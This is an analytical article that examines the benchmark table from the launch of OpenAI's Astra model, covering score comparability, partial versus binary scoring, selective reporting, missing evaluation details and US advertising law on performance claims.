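The table doesn't fully support the announcement's boldest claims. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra trails at least one Claude model in three of the six coding rows. Two of those gaps are under half a point, so the top models seem about level at coding. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the row closest to a measure of general intelligence, Astra comes fourth, behind all three Claude models.

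OpenAI ran most of the tests on its own models, through its research environment or its public interface. For most rows, it doesn't say who tested the competing models.

| Test | Who wrote it | Who ran it | Astra | Best rival shown | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Outsiders | OpenAI; not stated for rivals | 59.3% | Opus 5, 55.5% | Neither the set of tasks nor the scoring rule |
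| OSWorld 2.0 | Outsiders | OpenAI; the test's authors for Claude | 72.6% | Opus 5, 70.2% | Partial credit, offline tasks only |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Outsiders | OpenAI; not stated for rivals | 92.7% | Fable 5, 87.3% | No tools; the rival's score comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Outsiders | OpenAI; not stated for rivals | 57.9% | Fable 5.1, 55.8% | Only the version |
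| GPQA-Diamond | Outsiders | OpenAI; not stated for rivals | 96.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3% | Nothing specific |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI; not stated for rivals | 57.2% | Fable 5.1, 65.0% | Tools allowed, but not which |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | 61.2 | Fable 5.1, 65.7 | Only the version |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | OpenAI, including the Claude models | 63.4% | Fable 5, 60.9% | GPT-5.4 graded the answers; scores adjusted for length |

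Some of these leads are tiny. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so Astra's advantage over Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than two questions.

The first row is hard to interpret without more detail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, which a model does with real software. The benchmark's paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), divides the tasks into three tiers by difficulty. On a subset done mostly by typing commands, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the easiest tier, 19.0% of the middle tier and none of the hardest. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra but doesn't name a tier or say whether unfinished tasks earned credit.

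### One column, several setups

OpenAI changed Astra's setup from row to row in the launch table, and a note under the table says the scores are "the maximum at any effort". A customer who picks one effort level may therefore not get all of these results, even though the column looks like a description of one product.

Taking the maximum also inflates the score slightly through chance, as it did with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. If five effort levels are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. OpenAI's note may apply to the rivals too, but the models weren't all tested at the same number of effort levels. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, ARC Prize tested Astra at six and Opus 5 at one.

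The footnotes disclose several other differences:

- On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses.
- On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and write code that its maintainers could merge. It says it did not optimise them for the test, and Astra still finished slightly behind Fable 5.
- On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Claude's scores come from a version of the test with three modifications.
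- On ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models. It says they work so fast that this made little difference.

The security scores are the least representative of the product customers can buy. The announcement puts Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a security test, near the top, but OpenAI had turned off the production safeguards for that test. The version on sale refuses to write even a demonstration attack, so a customer who repeated the test would get a much lower score.

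OpenAI also discloses details that weaken its own claims. On a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, the table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, Sol ran into a limit of 300 turns and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 3.4. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without its source code, the table uses Astra's score for a single attempt, 88.0%, although OpenAI could have used the 99.2% Astra scored within four attempts.

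These disclosures make OpenAI's table very different from the results presented at the launch of Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. OpenAI varied the settings and safeguards around Astra and mostly disclosed this, but a reader who looks only at the column of scores will miss the variation.

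### Humanity's Last Exam: a result that favours a rival

Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the lowest of the four models shown. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Fable 5 63.8% and Opus 5 63.6%. If each model answered all 2,500 questions, the 7.8-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI doesn't name the tools, give a token budget or say who tested the Claude models, and these details might affect the scores. If the tools included a web browser, the score also depends on whether the tester blocked sites that reprint the answers. Nothing suggests that the Claude models found answers on such sites, but the row has too little information to rule it out. The table also omits the score of Sol, Astra's predecessor, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved on it.

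OpenAI doesn't explain why it included the result. It may have wanted to be candid, or expected readers to notice if a well-known test was missing. It leaves the score out of the announcement's main text, which says that Astra "sets new records across a suite of math and science evaluations".

On OpenAI's discussion forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* includes only favorable results in its opening claims, which call the model state-of-the-art on Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench, ScreenSpot-Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra does lead in all six rows of the table, but the opening claims don't mention the harness behind the ARC-AGI-3 score or OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

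### OSWorld 2.0: credit for unfinished work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can do long jobs on a computer, and it has two scores that differ greatly. XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced it in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) because the earlier version had become too easy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up edition of the earlier version, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

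The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the model has to read a guide and file an expense claim, finding the right amounts among messy receipts and matching them to emails and bank charges. Partway through, a new email changes what the model has to do. The model must also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting the claim.

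The grader checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The binary score is the share of tasks on which the model earns full credit. The partial score is the average credit earned across all tasks. Suppose a model earns full credit on three of ten tasks and 60% on each of the others. Its binary score is 30%, and its partial score is (3 × 100 + 7 × 60)/10, or 72%.

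OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, which should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. A reader who instead compares it with Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6%, the best in the benchmark's paper, will wrongly conclude that Astra did three and a half times as well. Comparing the partial scores is still inexact because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same August release, counts 82 of these tasks.

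OpenAI labels the score as partial but doesn't give the binary score. Results for other models allow a rough estimate. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists a run of Opus 5 with a partial score of 73.1% and a binary score of 33.3%, and one of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 69.6% and 39.3%. Simular, which helped write the benchmark, reports 73.0% and 28.3% for its own agent, according to Steel.dev, which tracks such results. If Astra is similar, it finished roughly 28% to 39% of the tasks.

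XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because, under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that misses one final check gets the same mark as one that achieves nothing. The partial score is therefore useful for tracking progress. But the binary score is XLANG Lab's primary measure and the one Epoch AI uses for its chart. It is also closer to what a customer needs, since an expense claim with most of the fields right may still go unpaid.

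Astra's lead in this row is also uncertain. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra. Snorkel's leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort with the same tool setting, with partial scores of 77.7% and 68.3%. That 9-point difference between entries for the same model is much larger than the gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table.

Fable 5.1 has only a dash in this row, although Anthropic had reported a partial score of 77.9% for it, higher than Astra's. Anthropic also published a binary score of 41.7%. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it didn't use those results. The modifications are a good reason to leave the 77.9% out of a direct comparison, but a reader who skips the footnote won't know that a higher score exists.

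### Terminal-Bench and the indices: outside runs of Astra

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, measured 60%. OpenAI's figure is slightly lower, so the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI inflated the score.

Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, also gives Astra 57.9%. Anthropic probably copied the number from OpenAI, a common practice that gives a rival no reason to complain. If so, the matching figure is not independent evidence of Astra's score. The outside result was about 2 points higher, so using the lower score made Astra look weaker.

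In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, about the same as the difference between two testers' results for Astra itself. Scores on this kind of test can easily shift by that much. Anthropic had found that computing resources alone could change scores by 6 points on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's results are therefore weak evidence that Astra beats Fable 5.1, but good evidence that it improved greatly on Sol, which scored 37.3%.

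Artificial Analysis also ran the tests for two indices in OpenAI's table. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports Artificial Analysis's findings, which are consistent with OpenAI's numbers. Astra matched Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index at a lower cost. It performed about as well as Sol on the Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9.

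The outside account includes the price, which OpenAI's table leaves out. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol. It used fewer tokens on the Intelligence Index, but not few enough to offset the higher price, so a customer with similar work would pay more for almost the same result. Based on the other index, a customer who mainly needs help with code might reach the opposite conclusion.

These comparisons also go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now gives the model 57 on a later version of the index, so a buyer who compares the 61.2 on OpenAI's launch page with a newer model's score will overrate Astra.

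### How developers choose what to report

Researchers know more about which benchmarks developers report than about how developers choose them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected every test in the main tables of five release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers. It kept the tests that appeared in at least two reports, on the assumption that several developers had independently chosen them as important evidence. But the choices may not be fully independent, because once one company reports a test, its competitors have a reason to report it too.

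*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no MMLU score for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic reported none for Opus 5. Saturation is a likely reason, but the study warns that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or to present the model in a certain way. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that the usual practice lets companies report the tests on which a model does well and leave out the rest.

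OpenAI explains some of the blanks in Astra's table in a footnote, which says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were left out of three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry because they refused most of the questions. Scoring those refusals as wrong answers would have understated the models' knowledge. But OpenAI also left out Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the footnote doesn't mention. The only other model with scores in those rows is Sol, which Astra beats by 0.4 points on one test and 1.9 on another.

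*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs in benchmark scores that developers tune their models for well-known tests or report results selectively. Either practice should make models look more able on those tests than on others. The researchers compared estimates of each model's ability from nine benchmarks that they judged developers had optimised for and ten that they judged developers had not. They found no statistically significant evidence of tuning or strategic reporting.

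That finding makes a very large, general distortion less likely, but 19 benchmarks give only a rough estimate and can't rule out a smaller one. A smaller distortion could still matter, because a few points are enough to change the order in a launch table. The researchers also couldn't include results that a developer obtained but never published, which would be the most direct evidence of selective reporting.

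### What launches leave out

None of Astra's 40 rows covers bias, privacy or electricity use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typical of the industry. It examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came from developers and 20 contained results from both.

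The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They gave each subject a score for how much detail it received:

- 0 if the report didn't mention an evaluation;
- 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias;
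- 2 for a concrete result without enough explanation of the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates how much better outsiders are at reporting. The researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so they included a study of bias because it reported on bias. But they gave a developer's report a zero for every subject it skipped. A developer that received full marks on two subjects and skipped the other five would average only 0.86.

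Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8%) gave any information about data and moderation work. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap because they don't know whom a company employs or on what terms. They also can't easily assess environmental impact, which requires knowing how much computing a company used and where.

Developers used to report more. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague statements for the most recent release in the study. Environmental reporting fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had evidently been able to measure bias and environmental impact, so difficulty alone can't explain why they began reporting less.

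Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't report on environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common such motives are, but these are among the few direct accounts of how developers decide what to evaluate and report. The study scored reports only on how much they explained, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was sound.

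### Missing test details

Even when a developer publishes a score, it often leaves out what an outsider would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured this across about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software gathers results from leaderboards, testing tools and other public sources, and matches different names for the same model or test. It then checks whether each record includes a minimum set of details. Every record needs the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. For tests in which a model works through many steps, the record also needs the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run.

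At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results reported by both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers supplied 0.0%.

A figure of exactly zero calls for some caution, because some developers publish such settings in a footnote or a long system card, where the software may not have collected them. But a reader would also have trouble finding them there. Astra's table has a note about maximum effort, but it doesn't include the effort level used for each score or a token limit for any row.

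For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had tested the same model with the same measure, 94 (about half) had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for sampling error, so some of these differences are due to chance, especially on small tests. Still, when a buyer sees a single score, another tester might well have got a noticeably different one. Astra's Terminal-Bench result is better supported than most because two testers got scores about 2 points apart.

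### Advertising law

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective product claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, can treat a claim without such a basis as deceptive. If an advertisement says that a test proves something, the company needs at least the evidence it claims to have. Accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading overall impression.

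Under these rules, a precise benchmark claim is fairly easy to defend. OpenAI's OSWorld row gives the version, the set of tasks and the kind of score, so OpenAI needs records of a test that produced 72.6% under those conditions. OpenAI would need different evidence to tell customers that Astra completes 72.6% of office tasks.

Broad claims are harder to judge. Vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as fact are usually legal, and "the world's most intelligent model" may be one of them. But a buyer may take it more literally when it appears above a table of scores. The claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering is also hard to judge. A critic could cite the three coding rows in which it trails, while OpenAI could cite the other three and its customers' experience.

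In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the tool was far less accurate than Workado had advertised. The FTC's order bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

The Workado case was simpler than a dispute over a launch's benchmark table would be. The company had advertised how well its product did its one job, so a test of that job could disprove the claim. A benchmark score can be correct and still mislead a buyer about how well the model will do the buyer's own work. In the cases it published through 2025, the FTC doesn't appear to have challenged a benchmark score quoted by a large language model developer.
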